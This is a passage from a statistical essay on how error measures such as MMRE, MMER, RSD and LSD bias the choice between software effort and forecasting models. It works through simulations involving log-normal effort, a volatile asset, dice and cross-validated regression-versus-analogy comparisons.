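An error of 500 hours on a 100-point project and one of 5,000 hours on a 1,000-point project both become 5 hours per function point. This scaling comes from a model in which the random part of effort is proportional to size, y = α + βx + xε. Dividing the equation by x leaves ε as the error term, and RSD estimates its standard deviation.

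Both MRE and RSD divide by something that grows with the project, but RSD lacks MRE's bias. RSD divides by the project's size, which the forecaster knows before the project starts, so the divisor is fixed for any given project. Dividing a squared error by a fixed number does not change the best forecast, which is still the mean. MRE divides by the actual effort, which the forecaster does not know in advance.

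The logarithmic standard deviation (LSD) works with the difference between the logarithms, e = ln y − ln ŷ:

LSD = √[ Σ(e + s²/2)² / (n − 1) ]

Here s² is the estimated variance of the e values. Without the term s²/2, the best forecast for a log-normal distribution would be the median, as it is for the squared log accuracy ratio. The term moves the best forecast up to the mean. For a σ of 0.6 and a large sample, the LSD is about 0.60 for a perfect forecast of the mean and about 0.63 for a perfect forecast of the median.

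### How often the true model should have the better score

By the log-normal formulas, the true model should have a lower MMRE than the slope-0.970 model in practically all of 1,000 samples, but a lower MMER in only about 280. The slope-0.970 model's forecasts are too high, and MMRE penalises high forecasts heavily, so this comparison alone does not show that MMRE is an excellent measure or MMER a poor one.

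The probability that one model beats another on a sample of 30 projects depends on the average difference between their errors and on how much it varies between projects. The table gives the expected number of wins for the true model against each of the four rivals. These numbers come from a normal approximation, adjusted for skewness, and are not the study's own counts. They are rounded to the nearest ten. For the two slope models, the calculation uses 500 function points for every project.

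| Rival | MMRE | MMER | RSD | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept 2.50 (too low) | 20 | 1,000 | 970 | 990 |
| Slope 0.920 (too low) | 0 | 950 | 700 | 730 |
| Slope 0.970 (too high) | 1,000 | 280 | 790 | 760 |
| Intercept 3.50 (too high) | 1,000 | 610 | 990 | 980 |

Whether the true model has the lower MMRE depends almost entirely on whether the rival model's forecasts are too low or too high. Myrtveit and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2003 study, later summarized it as showing that MMRE tends to rank a bad model first if its slope or intercept is smaller than the true model's.

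The slope-0.920 model beats the true model on MMRE even more regularly than the intercept-2.50 model does, although its average advantage is only half as large. This is because its forecasts are close to those of the true model, so the two models' errors rise and fall together. For example, a project that takes unexpectedly few hours raises the MMRE of both. The difference between their scores therefore varies little from sample to sample, and even a small average advantage is enough for the slope-0.920 model to score better in nearly every sample.

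The counts for RSD and LSD are well below 1,000 for the two slope models, mostly because of sampling error rather than bias. The mean effort of 30 projects of equal size has a standard error of about 12%, and the slope-0.920 model is only 13% too low for a project of 500 function points. A sample that happens to contain easy projects will make the wrong model look right under any reasonable measure.

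With larger samples, the true model would more often have the lower RSD but less often the lower MMER or MMRE. With 100 projects in each sample, it would have a lower RSD than the slope-0.970 model about 91% of the time, up from 79%, but a lower MMER only about 13% of the time, down from about 28%. Its chance of having a lower MMRE than the intercept-2.50 model is about 13% with ten projects, 2% with thirty and almost zero with a hundred.

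PRED(25), the other traditional measure in the field, is not much help in identifying the true model. On average, the true model's predictions are within 25% of the actual value for about 31% of projects, compared with 29% for the intercept-2.50 model, and a sample of 30 can easily reverse that gap. At 500 function points, the share for the slope-0.920 model is 33%, slightly better than for the true model.

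### Is the mean the right standard?

In the study, a measure succeeds if it gives the better score to the model that predicts the mean. This standard is reasonable for a company that adds up its forecasts, because only means add up to the expected total.

Someone who wanted to forecast the most likely effort (the mode) would judge the same results differently. The mode for a 500-point project is 4,230 hours, which is also the forecast with the lowest expected MMRE. The intercept-2.50 model therefore predicts the mode almost perfectly, and the "true" model is 72% too high. By this standard, MMRE correctly ranks both low models ahead of the true one, and RSD and LSD usually rank them incorrectly. This argument applies Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl's 2022 defence of MMRE to the simulation. It works well here because the simulated effort is exactly log-normal.

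The median for the same project is 6,070 hours, which is closer to the slope-0.920 model's 6,300 than to the true model's 7,260. The slope-0.920 model's expected MAR is therefore about 4% lower than the true model's. If MAR ranked the slope-0.920 model first, the study would count this as an error, even though it is the correct ranking for a measure that targets the median.

An ordinary regression on logarithms would also fail the test if the analyst simply converted its forecasts back to hours. With unlimited data from this population, it would find an intercept of 2.85 instead of 3.03, because it estimates the median. Its forecasts would be 16% too low by the study's standard, but it would beat the true model on MMRE.

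The simulation thus shows that MMRE picks the wrong model when the models are supposed to forecast the mean, which is a narrower claim than that MMRE picks bad models. This does not justify using MMRE in the studies that Foss and his colleagues had in mind, since regression models seldom forecast the mode.

### Other rivals and other populations

The researchers chose the four rival models by hand, and two of them score close to the best possible under MMRE and MMER. Other rivals would hardly have changed the result for MMRE, because in this population any model that multiplies the true mean by a constant between about 0.24 and 1 has a lower expected MMRE than the true model. Even a model that forecast a quarter of the mean effort for every project would score slightly better than the true model.

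The choice of rival models matters much more for MMER. Only multipliers between 1 and about 1.47 beat the true mean. The slope-0.970 model lies inside this range, but the intercept-3.50 model, at 1.60, lies just outside it. If the study had used only the two rivals with wrong intercepts, the true model would usually have had a lower MMER than each of them, and MMER might have seemed an acceptable replacement. The high rival would have exposed the bias if its intercept had been 3.20 instead of 3.50.

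In practice, researchers also never have the true model among their candidates, so they compare wrong models with each other. Of the rivals here, the intercept-2.50 model is 41% too low and has an expected MMRE of 0.45, while the slope-0.970 model is about 18% too high and has an expected MMRE of 0.85. MMRE therefore ranks the model with the much larger error in the mean far ahead.

The simulation used only one population, with a σ of 0.6. Had the projects been more predictable, with a σ of 0.3, the true model would normally have beaten the grossly low intercept-2.50 model, with an expected MMRE of 0.26 against 0.37. It would still have lost to the slightly low slope-0.920 model, whose MMRE would have been about 0.24, because the best forecast under MMRE would have been 0.87 times the mean.

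The formulas show all of this for log-normal effort, which a simulation with one σ and one sample size could not do on its own.

The simulation is also limited because all five models use only the number of function points as input and differ only in how they convert it into hours. This isolates bias in the measures very well, but it leaves out the usual situation in which one model uses better information than another.

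### The limits of RSD and LSD

RSD and LSD did well in the calculated counts partly because the population fits their assumptions. Effort is log-normal, which makes the s²/2 term of LSD exactly right, and the random part of effort grows almost in proportion to size, as RSD assumes.

Myrtveit and colleagues acknowledge that RSD works only for models with one predictor. If a model uses size, team experience and programming language, there is no obvious x to divide by. They consider this a minor restriction, since many software studies predict effort from function points alone. They also warn that RSD may work less well if effort rises much faster or much more slowly than size. In the simulated population the exponent is 0.943, which is close enough to 1 that this doesn't matter.

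RSD's drawback is noise more than bias. For any fixed size, the mean is the best forecast under RSD, whatever the distribution. But if the random part of effort does not grow in proportion to size, some projects get too much influence and the ranking becomes less stable.

LSD suits multiplicative models, such as y = A·x^B, but Myrtveit and colleagues caution that it may be inappropriate for additive ones. The forecast that scores best on LSD equals the mean only if effort is log-normal. For the gamma distribution from the previous section, which has a mean of 1,000 hours, that forecast is about 1,050 hours, and for the Pareto distribution with the same mean it is about 930. Both are much closer to the mean than the forecasts that score best on MMRE, which are 347 and 630 hours respectively.

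Another weakness is that s² comes from the residuals of the model being tested. Models with different scatter therefore get different corrections, so they are scored by slightly different formulas. This is not a problem in the simulation, where all five models have practically the same scatter, but it could be when a regression is compared with a method whose errors follow another pattern.

### A sweeping conclusion and a milder one

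The 2002 working paper and the 2003 journal article describe the same study, but the article states its conclusion less strongly. The working paper's abstract states that MMRE "does not select the best model", while the article's abstract states that MMRE "does not always select the best model". The article also calls choosing the best model one purpose of MMRE, whereas the working paper treats it as the obvious purpose.

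The working paper and the article differ most on the consequences for earlier research. The working paper calls them "dramatic" for 15 to 25 years of findings, while the article finds only "some doubt" about studies that used MMRE to compare models.

The theory fits the milder version better. When the rival's forecasts are too high, as those of the slope-0.970 model are, the true model should have the lower MMRE in practically every sample, so MMRE does sometimes identify the best model. The bias also doesn't mean that all earlier findings were wrong. A published ranking is most suspect if the winning model also had the lower forecasts, and more credible if it had the higher ones, because it then won in spite of the bias. Readers can sort the old studies this way only if they know the forecasts or at least their average, which can't be worked out from the MMRE alone.

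Both versions advise against using MMRE to compare models and recommend relying on theoretical reasons for a model, together with other measures. The article also says that its authors had no universal replacement for MMRE. This fits the calculated counts, in which MMER has its own bias, and RSD and LSD work best under conditions the simulation happened to meet.

The Finnish projects illustrate what a theoretical reason can look like. Myrtveit and colleagues report an ordinary straight line through them, effort = 877 + 8.77 · FP, alongside the logarithmic model, effort = 5.47 · FP^1.05. The straight line predicts 877 hours for a project with zero function points, whereas the logarithmic model predicts zero. The straight line also suits the data poorly because their scatter grows with project size. An analyst can prefer the logarithmic model for these reasons before calculating any error measure.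 The same reasoning would not have helped much in the simulation, because all five of its models have the same form and predict zero hours for zero function points.

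## Simulations with asset prices, dice and regression data

In the 2003 simulation, effort was log-normal and all five models used the same information about each project. Gneiting changed both conditions in a simulation of a volatile asset. He compared a forecaster who knows all there is to know about the next day with two who know nothing about it.

### Three forecasters of a volatile asset

The asset's value on day t is y_t, the square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v_t. The variance follows the rule

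v_t = 0.20·y_(t−1) + 0.75·v_(t−1) + 0.05

A large value yesterday raises today's variance, and the effect fades over the following days. Financial analysts use rules like this because calm and turbulent periods in markets tend to cluster. Given the past, the mean of y_t is v_t, and v_t averages 1 over the long run.

Three forecasters each made 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts. The statistician knows the rule and the current variance, and forecasts the true conditional mean, v_t. The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting thought there should be little dispute that the statistician is the most skilled.

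| Forecaster | Squared error | MAR | MMRE | MMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician scores best only on squared error. The pessimist has by far the lowest MMRE and, narrowly, the lowest MAR, while the optimist has the lowest MMER.

MMER divides by the forecast, so a forecast that is too high cannot have an error above 1. Someone who forecast one million every day would get an MMER of 1.00, hardly worse than the statistician's 0.97.

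The result for MAR is less troubling. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, but the statistician forecast the mean. Here the median is only 0.455·v_t, well below the mean, and the value falls below its mean on 68% of days. The expected MARs of the statistician and the pessimist are both close to 0.97, so another run could easily have put them in the opposite order.

Even the simulated squared errors are well below their expected values, which under the rule for v_t are about 11.1 for the statistician, 16.6 for the pessimist and 31.7 for the optimist. Rare bursts of extreme volatility account for much of the expected value, and 100,000 days will usually contain too few of them. The ranking is the same either way, but an average error may need more than 100,000 days of data to be accurate.

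### Why the percentage errors are so large

An MMRE of 258,000 means that the statistician's errors averaged 25.8 million percent of the actual values. The percentage is so large because each value is the square of a normal variable, and squaring a number close to zero brings it much closer. If the normal variable is 0.001, the value is 0.000001.

With a variance of 1, the chance of a value below a small ε is about 0.8·√ε. If ε is a hundred times smaller, such days are ten times rarer, but their MRE is a hundred times larger. Their contribution to the mean therefore grows as ε shrinks, and the expected MMRE of any positive forecast is infinite.

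The simulated averages are finite only because they cover a finite number of days. Over 100,000 days, the smallest value will typically be around one ten-billionth. A forecast of 1 for that day has an MRE of about ten billion, which alone adds 100,000 to the MMRE of the whole run. A longer simulation would not make the average converge, because it tends to grow in proportion to the number of days.

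On the days that decide the result, the MRE is almost equal to ŷ/y, so each forecaster's score is proportional to the size of the forecasts and no longer measures their accuracy. The optimist's forecast is a hundred times the pessimist's, so the optimist's MMRE is also a hundred times as large.

### The forecaster who knows the measure in advance

Gneiting then told the statistician beforehand which measure would decide the contest, and renamed him "Mr. Bayes". Mr. Bayes otherwise has the same knowledge as before, but issues the forecast with the best expected score on that measure.

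| Measure | Forecast by Mr. Bayes | His score | Statistician's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | v_t | 5.07 | 5.07 |
| MAR | 0.455·v_t | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| MMRE | 0.0000000001 | 1.00 | 258,000 |
| MMER | 2.366·v_t | 0.75 | 0.97 |

He now beats the optimist and the pessimist on every measure. But to do so on a day with a variance of 1, he has to give four different answers to what sounds like the same question, ranging from almost zero to 2.366.

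Knowing the measure restores the reward for skill under MAR and MMER, because the best forecasts under those measures still depend on v_t. It doesn't do so under MMRE, where Mr. Bayes gives the same tiny number every day. That forecast uses none of his knowledge of the asset, so anyone else could have made it.

Gneiting also scored the forecasters with a family of measures that are consistent for the mean, including squared error. The conditional mean is the best forecast under all of these measures, so the statistician does not need to adapt the forecast to each one.

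### One fair die

The squared normal variable is an extreme case, very skewed and very often close to zero. In *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, Kolassa and Martin (2011) got the same kind of bias from an ordinary die, with each roll standing for one period's demand for a product. The six outcomes are equally likely, and none is close to zero. The mean is 3.5, and any number from 3 to 4 is a median.

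The expected MMRE of a forecast is the average of its MREs over the six faces:

| Roll | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Forecast 3.5 | Forecast 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200% | 250% | 300% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 50% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| Average | 51.7% | 60.8% | 71.0% | 81.1% |

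A forecast of 2 has the lowest MMRE, and a forecast of 1 scores 59%. As SAS's *tumbling dice* (2011) points out, a constant forecast of 1, 2 or 3 has a lower MMRE than a forecast of the true mean.

A forecast of 2 has a lower MMRE than a forecast of 3, even though four of the six faces are above 2. Raising the forecast from 2 to 3 reduces the relative error by 33.3, 25, 20 and 16.7 percentage points on rolls of 3, 4, 5 and 6, a total of 95. But it increases the error by 100 points on a roll of 1 and by 50 on a roll of 2, a total of 150.

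SAS warns of chronic shortages if a company pays its forecasters for a low MMRE. Suppose a shop follows the forecast with the lowest MMRE and stocks two units a day, with none carried over. It falls short on every roll of 3 or more and misses about 48% of the demand. *Error measures*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, describes a subtler temptation for forecasters who understand the statistics, which is to take 10% off every forecast the software produces.

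Even in 30 rolls, always forecasting 2 gets a lower MMRE than always forecasting 3.5 about 94% of the time.

### Spread without skew

In software effort data, a long right tail and high variation occur together, so their effects on MMRE are hard to separate. Die rolls have a symmetric distribution, yet MMRE is still biased. Kolassa, in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, attributes this bias to a high coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 49% for a die.

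A die numbered 11 to 16 instead of 1 to 6 supports him. The distribution keeps its shape and standard deviation, but the coefficient of variation falls to 13%. The best forecast under MMRE is now 13, with a score of 11.0%, and the mean of 13.5 scores almost the same, at 11.4%.

Kolassa and Martin also tried four alternatives that people have proposed for the percentage error. Each divides by something else or puts a ceiling on the error, and each can encourage a biased forecast. For a fair die the best constant forecasts are:

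| Error measure | Best forecast | Its score | Score of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRE | 2 | 52% | 71% |
| Error divided by the forecast (MMER) | 5 | 37% | 43% |
| Error divided by the average of forecast and actual value | 4 | 46% | 47% |
| Error divided by the larger of the two | 4 | 34% | 35% |
| MRE with a ceiling of 100% | 3 | 44% | 46% |

Only MMRE and MMER lead to forecasts outside the range from 3 to 4, where the medians lie. The other three lead to forecasts half a point from the mean, but they score 3.5 nearly as well as their best forecast. This evidence hardly supports calling them as bad as MMRE, though a die can't show how they behave on a skewed distribution.

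### Regression data whose scatter grows with size

An analyst usually has to choose between several regression models for a set of cases of different sizes, a task that neither the asset nor the die example involves. In such data, the large cases usually scatter more widely than the small ones. In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, Tofallis (2015) simulated this by multiplying the model's value by a random error factor. A factor of 1.5 adds 50 hours to a 100-hour project and 500 hours to a 1,000-hour project.

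He compared MMRE and the log accuracy ratio as ways of selecting a model. MMRE systematically selected models that predicted too low, and the log accuracy ratio was far better at selecting the right one.

The log-normal formulas show how far apart the two measures can be. Let the error factor be log-normal with a median of 1 and a σ of 0.6, and let the true model state the median for each case. One rival is 20% too low everywhere and another is 25% too high, so both are wrong by the same factor. With samples of 30 cases, the calculated chances of choosing the true model over each rival (these are not Tofallis's own counts) are:

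| Rival | Chosen by MMRE | Chosen by squared log accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 5% | 85% |
| 25% too high | over 99% | 85% |

When all three models are compared together, MMRE ranks the true one first 5% of the time, and the squared log accuracy ratio does so 69% of the time. In pairwise comparisons with 100 cases, the log accuracy ratio ranks the true model above each rival 97% of the time, while MMRE almost never ranks it above the one that forecasts low.

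Both measures depend only on the ratio of forecast to actual value, so these rates are the same for a sample of small projects as for a sample of large ones, as long as the error factor has the same distribution in both.

The distribution of the error factor matters. If the factor is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, so that its mean and median are both 1, the forecast that minimizes MMRE is 13% too low. The squared log accuracy ratio is also biased here, but much less. The forecast that minimizes it is 4% too low, because the logarithm stretches the lower half of the range more than the upper half.

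### Fitting a model by minimising the measure

An analyst can also use an error measure earlier, to fit the model's parameters. For example, five projects might take 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.25 and 2 times the hours that a standard rate per function point implies. These ratios balance exactly, since 0.5 and 2 are reciprocals, as are 0.8 and 1.25.

The analyst wants a single multiplier for the standard rate. A multiplier of 1 gives an MMRE of 39%, and a multiplier of 0.8 gives 35.2%, the lowest possible. Choosing the multiplier by MMRE therefore cuts every future forecast by a fifth. Minimising the squared log accuracy ratio gives a multiplier of exactly 1.

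Tofallis proves that, in general, a least-squares fit to the log accuracy ratio predicts the geometric mean, which is the average of the logarithms converted back to the original scale. For the four invented projects at the start, the geometric mean is 669 hours, whereas the single forecast with the lowest MMRE was 200.

He considers this an important advantage because a model fitted by minimum MMRE does not predict any simple statistic, which limits theoretical analysis. That is a little harsh, since such a model predicts the weighted median derived earlier, which is well defined and equals the mode for log-normal data. But few people who fit a regression want the weighted median or the mode, and the geometric mean is easier to work with.

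It is still below the ordinary mean, so a company that fits its model this way and adds up the forecasts will budget too little.

### What the researcher chooses

In all three simulations, the researchers knew the rule that generated the outcomes because they had written it. *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (2025) points out that in a study of real data, real-world processes determine that rule.

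The die example is convincing because the rule behind it is completely known. Anyone can check all six outcomes and every possible forecast, so the result can't depend on a lucky sample or a conveniently chosen rival forecast. In *Know Your Errors!*, published in *Foresight*, Kolassa (2025) called for more simulations of this sort to find out how an error measure behaves in a variety of situations.

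According to *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), simulation studies that introduce a new method are prone to use data that suit it. Tofallis's study broadly fits this description because he proposed the log accuracy ratio and tested it on data with multiplicative errors, which a measure of ratios naturally suits. If the scatter were the same for small and large cases, the small ones would have too much influence on both of his measures.

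The researcher also chooses which model counts as right. In the log-normal example above, the true model predicted the median. If the right model is instead the one that predicts the mean, and its rival predicts the median, then with the same data the squared log accuracy ratio ranks the rival first in about 79% of samples of 30 cases.

The pessimist's absurd win in Gneiting's example similarly depends on the choice of distribution. If the asset's value had been log-normal around the same conditional means, with a σ of 0.6, the pessimist's MMRE would have been about 0.9 and the statistician's 0.67, so the statistician would have beaten the pessimist. A forecaster who always stated 58% of the true mean would have beaten them both, so MMRE would still have favoured forecasts that were too low.

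One remedy is to simulate several kinds of data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) simulated eight processes to compare TimesFM-3, a forecasting model that Google trained in advance on other data, with classical methods. TimesFM-3 had the lowest MMRE on six of them. On another, the seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier, had the lowest MMRE (2.360), followed by TimesFM-3 (2.801) and the automated classical model AutoARIMA (2.862).

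On the same process, AutoARIMA ranked first under the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) at every series length of 48 observations or more. MASE divides a method's mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast on past data. *Foundation or Formula?* attributes the change in ranking to MMRE's unequal treatment of high and low forecasts. This is plausible, but the two measures also weight individual errors differently, and the change in ranking alone doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

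The eighth process imitates a product that sells only occasionally. Each series it generates has at least one zero, so its MMRE is undefined. *Foundation or Formula?* notes that the measures disagree more on this process than on any other, yet a comparison by MMRE has to leave it out.

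## Simulations of the whole procedure for comparing models

The simulations so far mostly scored forecasts from rules that the researchers had fixed in advance. In a published comparison, the researcher must first fit the models, and often has only one small set of projects for both fitting and testing them. According to Myrtveit and colleagues, researchers in software effort estimation usually take a single data set, run a cross-validation, calculate an error measure such as MMRE, and declare the model with the best score the winner. In their 2005 study, they simulated all these steps together to see how often the procedure would pick the same winner on a new sample.

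### Leave-one-out cross-validation

A model tends to look more accurate than it is on the projects used to fit it, because it has partly adapted to their quirks. Cross-validation tests it on projects left out of the fitting. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst removes one project, fits the model to the rest, forecasts the removed project and records the error. After repeating this for every project, the analyst averages the errors. With 40 projects, the analyst fits the model 40 times, each time to 39 projects.

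Another version, tenfold cross-validation, removes a tenth of the projects at a time. Myrtveit and colleagues chose leave-one-out because it is closer to practice, where a company with 40 past projects would use all of them to forecast the next one. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) finds that leave-one-out generally has the lowest variance among cross-validation methods under conventional learning conditions, although statisticians have often argued that its results are more variable. Leave-one-out also involves no random split. The result of tenfold cross-validation depends on which projects are grouped together, and *A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation* (2021) shows the same model's score changing from run to run.

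### Regression against analogy on 1,000 samples

The simulated population has the same regression line and the same σ (0.79) as the Finnish data. As in the 2003 simulation, the line gives the mean effort. The researchers drew 1,000 samples of 40 projects, with sizes spread evenly over the range in the Finnish data.

On each sample they compared a regression on logarithms, which has the right form for this population, with estimation by analogy, which forecasts a project's effort as the average effort of the k past projects closest to it in size. In the real Finnish data, for example, the closest match to a new project of 1,300 function points has 1,282 function points and took 22,670 hours. With k = 1, analogy therefore forecasts 22,670 hours, while the regression line gives only about 10,200. If k covers all 38 projects, every new project gets the same forecast of 7,573 hours.

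For each sample, the researchers ran the cross-validation with every possible k. They kept the k with the lowest MMRE when comparing the two models on MMRE, and the k with the lowest MAR when comparing them on MAR. The regression had no such setting, and they always fitted it by least squares. Myrtveit and colleagues acknowledge that this favours analogy.

Two of the measures use variants of the relative error. The mean balanced relative error (MBRE) averages the absolute error divided by the forecast or the actual value, whichever is smaller. The mean inverted balanced relative error (MIBRE) uses the larger of the two instead. The last column below, calculated from the published win rates, gives the chance that two independent studies of 40 projects each would produce different winners.

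| Measure | Usual winner | Share of samples won | Chance that two studies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRE | Analogy | 99.4% | 1% |
| MMER | Regression | 97.2% | 5% |
| MBRE | Regression | 91.9% | 15% |
| MAR | Regression | 84.6% | 26% |
| MIBRE | Regression | about 69% | 43% |

Myrtveit and colleagues conclude that the procedure is unreliable in two senses, because the winner depends on the measure and, for most measures, also on the sample. Dependence on the sample could explain part of the disagreement between published studies. Under MAR, about one pair of studies in four would contradict each other even if every study were done flawlessly on the same kind of project.

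MMRE, however, is the most reliable measure in the table, because it picks the same model in 994 of 1,000 samples. It may be badly biased, but this consistency contradicts an earlier working paper, *SW Cost Estimation* (2002), which stated that cross-validation with MMRE gives "completely arbitrary results" for methods like analogy.

### A result that the formulas do not predict

The first two rows of that table are hard to reconcile with the log-normal formulas. Regression on logarithms estimates the median, while analogy averages similar projects and so estimates the mean, which is 37% higher in this population. MMRE favours low forecasts, so it should favour regression here, and MMER should favour analogy if k is large enough. In the published results, MMRE favours analogy and MMER favours regression.

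Here are the expected scores if the similar projects are all the same size as the new one. MAR is given as a share of the mean effort, and the row for five projects is approximate.

| Forecast | MMRE | MMER | MBRE | MAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True median (the target of the regression) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Effort of one similar project | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 0.85 |
| Average of five similar projects | 1.19 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 0.68 |
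| True mean (average of very many) | 1.12 | 0.61 | 1.30 | 0.61 |

The regression should win under MBRE and MAR, as it did. The scores should be close under MIBRE, where the expected score is 0.41 for the true median and 0.43 for the true mean, which fits a win rate of only 69%. Under MMRE, though, no choice of k brings analogy's score close to the regression's.

Myrtveit and colleagues explain their result by saying that a model tuned to minimise MMRE will "underfit", or forecast below the centre of the data. But tuning k, the number of projects averaged, cannot lower the forecasts the way a smaller intercept would. Picking the k that happens to give the lowest MMRE in each sample would improve analogy's MMRE somewhat, but probably not by the 0.3 or more needed.

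All five results would fit the formulas if the simulation had swapped MMRE and MMER. This is a conjecture, and the article defines both measures correctly. Until someone reruns the simulation, the 99.4% figure is weak evidence that MMRE favours analogy over regression. The finding that different measures pick different winners holds even if the two were swapped.

### Tuning and judging by the same measure

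The mechanism that Myrtveit and colleagues describe is still a danger for methods that can lower their forecasts. Suppose a method forecasts the true median in the same population, multiplied by an adjustable constant. Tuning to minimise MMRE would lower the constant from 1 to about 0.54. The expected MMRE would fall from 0.78 to 0.57, and by calculation the tuned method would beat the untuned one in about 96% of samples of 40 projects, without having learned anything about the projects. A neural network that minimises percentage errors during training can learn the same reduction without a separate setting for it.

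MMRE's bias then has two effects: tuning to MMRE lowers the forecasts, and judging by MMRE favours low forecasts. If the analyst had tuned to MMRE but judged by MAR, the evaluation would have exposed the effect of the tuning.

Tuning also gives a smaller advantage that does not depend on MMRE. The researchers chose k using the errors on the left-out projects, then tested the model on the same errors. Some values of k do well on a particular sample by luck, and choosing the k with the lowest error favours them. This advantage is limited because neighbouring values of k give nearly the same forecasts. An analyst can avoid it by leaving out one project, choosing k by a second cross-validation among the other 39, and then forecasting the one left out.

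To check how much the tuning mattered, Myrtveit and colleagues ran a variant in which they always chose k by MBRE, whichever measure they used to evaluate the result. The pattern of winners was similar but less consistent. Choosing k by the same measure used for evaluation therefore strengthened the pattern but was not its main cause.

They suggest that this may explain why new machine-learning methods so often beat regression, since MMRE was the most common measure. Their simulation supports this explanation less well than they thought, because the MMRE row is in doubt, but the explanation remains plausible for any method that, unlike least squares, can adapt to MMRE. Menzies and Shepperd (2012), in *Special issue on repeatable results in software engineering prediction*, point to another cause, which is that researchers spend more time debugging and refining their own method than its rivals.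 They recommend blind analysis, in which one team runs the models and a second team compares the results without knowing which model produced which.

*A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation* gives an example of a new method whose reported advantage looks doubtful. In 2014, Bardsiri and colleagues combined analogy with clustering and a search algorithm, and reported that this hybrid beat neural networks and two kinds of regression. They estimated its error from a single tenfold cross-validation. A simple linear model with nothing to tune was comparable to the hybrid on MMRE and PRED(25).

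### How much MMRE varies in a small sample

*Comparative studies of the model evaluation criterions mmre and pred* (Port and Korte, 2008) compares two criteria, MMRE and PRED(25). Both are averages over a sample of projects, so each has a standard error, which is the typical distance between its value in one sample and its value over infinitely many projects.

For the population above and a forecaster who states the true median, MRE has a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 1.07. The standard error of MMRE over n projects is therefore 1.07/√n. About 25% of the forecasts are within 25% of the actual value, so the standard error of PRED(25) is √(0.25 · 0.75 / n).

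| Projects | Standard error of MMRE | Standard error of PRED(25) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.20 | 8 points |
| 40 | 0.17 | 7 points |
| 100 | 0.11 | 4 points |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 points |

For the same perfectly informed forecaster, the MMRE falls between roughly 0.5 and 1.2 in 95% of samples of 40 projects. Much of this variation comes from a few projects. The worst overestimate in a sample typically has an MRE above 400%, which alone adds more than 0.1 to the MMRE.

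A trustworthy comparison can need hundreds of projects. Suppose a second model has better information, which reduces σ by about a tenth, from 0.79 to 0.715, and expected MMRE from 0.78 to 0.68. If two teams each test one of the models on their own projects, each team needs about 500 projects before the better model has a 95% chance of getting the lower MMRE. With PRED(25), each team needs about 1,600, because the improvement raises PRED(25) by only two and a half percentage points. Testing both models on the same projects takes fewer, because an unusual project then affects both scores.

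Comparisons between papers lack that advantage. Menzies and Shepperd warn against comparing accuracy figures from different papers when different people produced them with different set-ups. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025) still makes such a comparison. It compares a tuned version of LASSO, a regression that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting, with figures from other papers and ranks it first, with an MMRE of 0.049 and a PRED(25) of 100%. The next best MMRE in the comparison is 0.0565.

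Several of the rival PRED figures probably come from only 21 projects, since 76.19% and 90.47%, for example, correspond to 16/21 and 19/21. If the relative errors were roughly normal, an MMRE of 0.049 on a sample of that size would have a standard error of about 0.008, which is slightly more than the winning margin.

Small samples also make the fitted models unstable. Menzies and Shepperd describe an experiment with COCOMO, an effort formula that adjusts for factors such as the team's experience. The researchers fitted the formula to twenty random subsets of a NASA data set, each with about two thirds of the projects. Five of the coefficients changed sign between subsets, so each of those factors appeared to increase effort in some fits and reduce it in others.

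### Which errors more data removes

Myrtveit and colleagues did not see how a larger sample could make the results consistent. That is too pessimistic about random error, which a large enough sample would overcome. A win rate of 84.6% under MAR means that the regression's average advantage is about one standard error. Quadrupling the sample to 160 projects would halve the standard error, and if the advantage stayed the same, the regression would win in about 98% of samples. The advantage would probably shrink somewhat, because analogy improves when the data contain more projects of similar size, so a reliable comparison may take more than 160 projects.

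Adding more projects does not remove MMRE's bias toward low forecasts. Under MMRE, the method that multiplies the median by 0.54 wins in about 96% of samples of 40 projects and in practically all samples of 160. More data does not help an analyst who fits a model by MMRE either. De Myttenaere and colleagues show that an optimal model exists for MAPE, as it does for squared error. With more projects, a sufficiently flexible model fitted by MAPE gets closer to that optimum, which is the low weighted median derived earlier.

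Researchers who use several measures at once can still choose the wrong model. In *Validity and reliability of evaluation procedures in comparative studies of effort prediction models* (2012), as Menzies and Shepperd summarise it, Stensrud and Myrtveit argue that MMRE, MMER, MBRE and MIBRE can each systematically select the inferior model, and that agreement among the parts of a combined measure does not prevent this. This can happen because measures may share a bias. MMRE and the squared percentage error, for instance, both reward forecasts that are too low, so they will often agree on the same wrong model. When the parts disagree, according to the paper, they only make the conclusions less stable.

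Significance tests account only for random error. They can show that a difference in MMRE is too large to be chance, but a model that wins by forecasting low will easily pass such a test on a large sample. In their simulation study *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, Costantini and Kunst (2018) note that adding a significance test to a comparison tends to increase support for the simpler model. This would at least work against the advantage of a heavily tuned new model.

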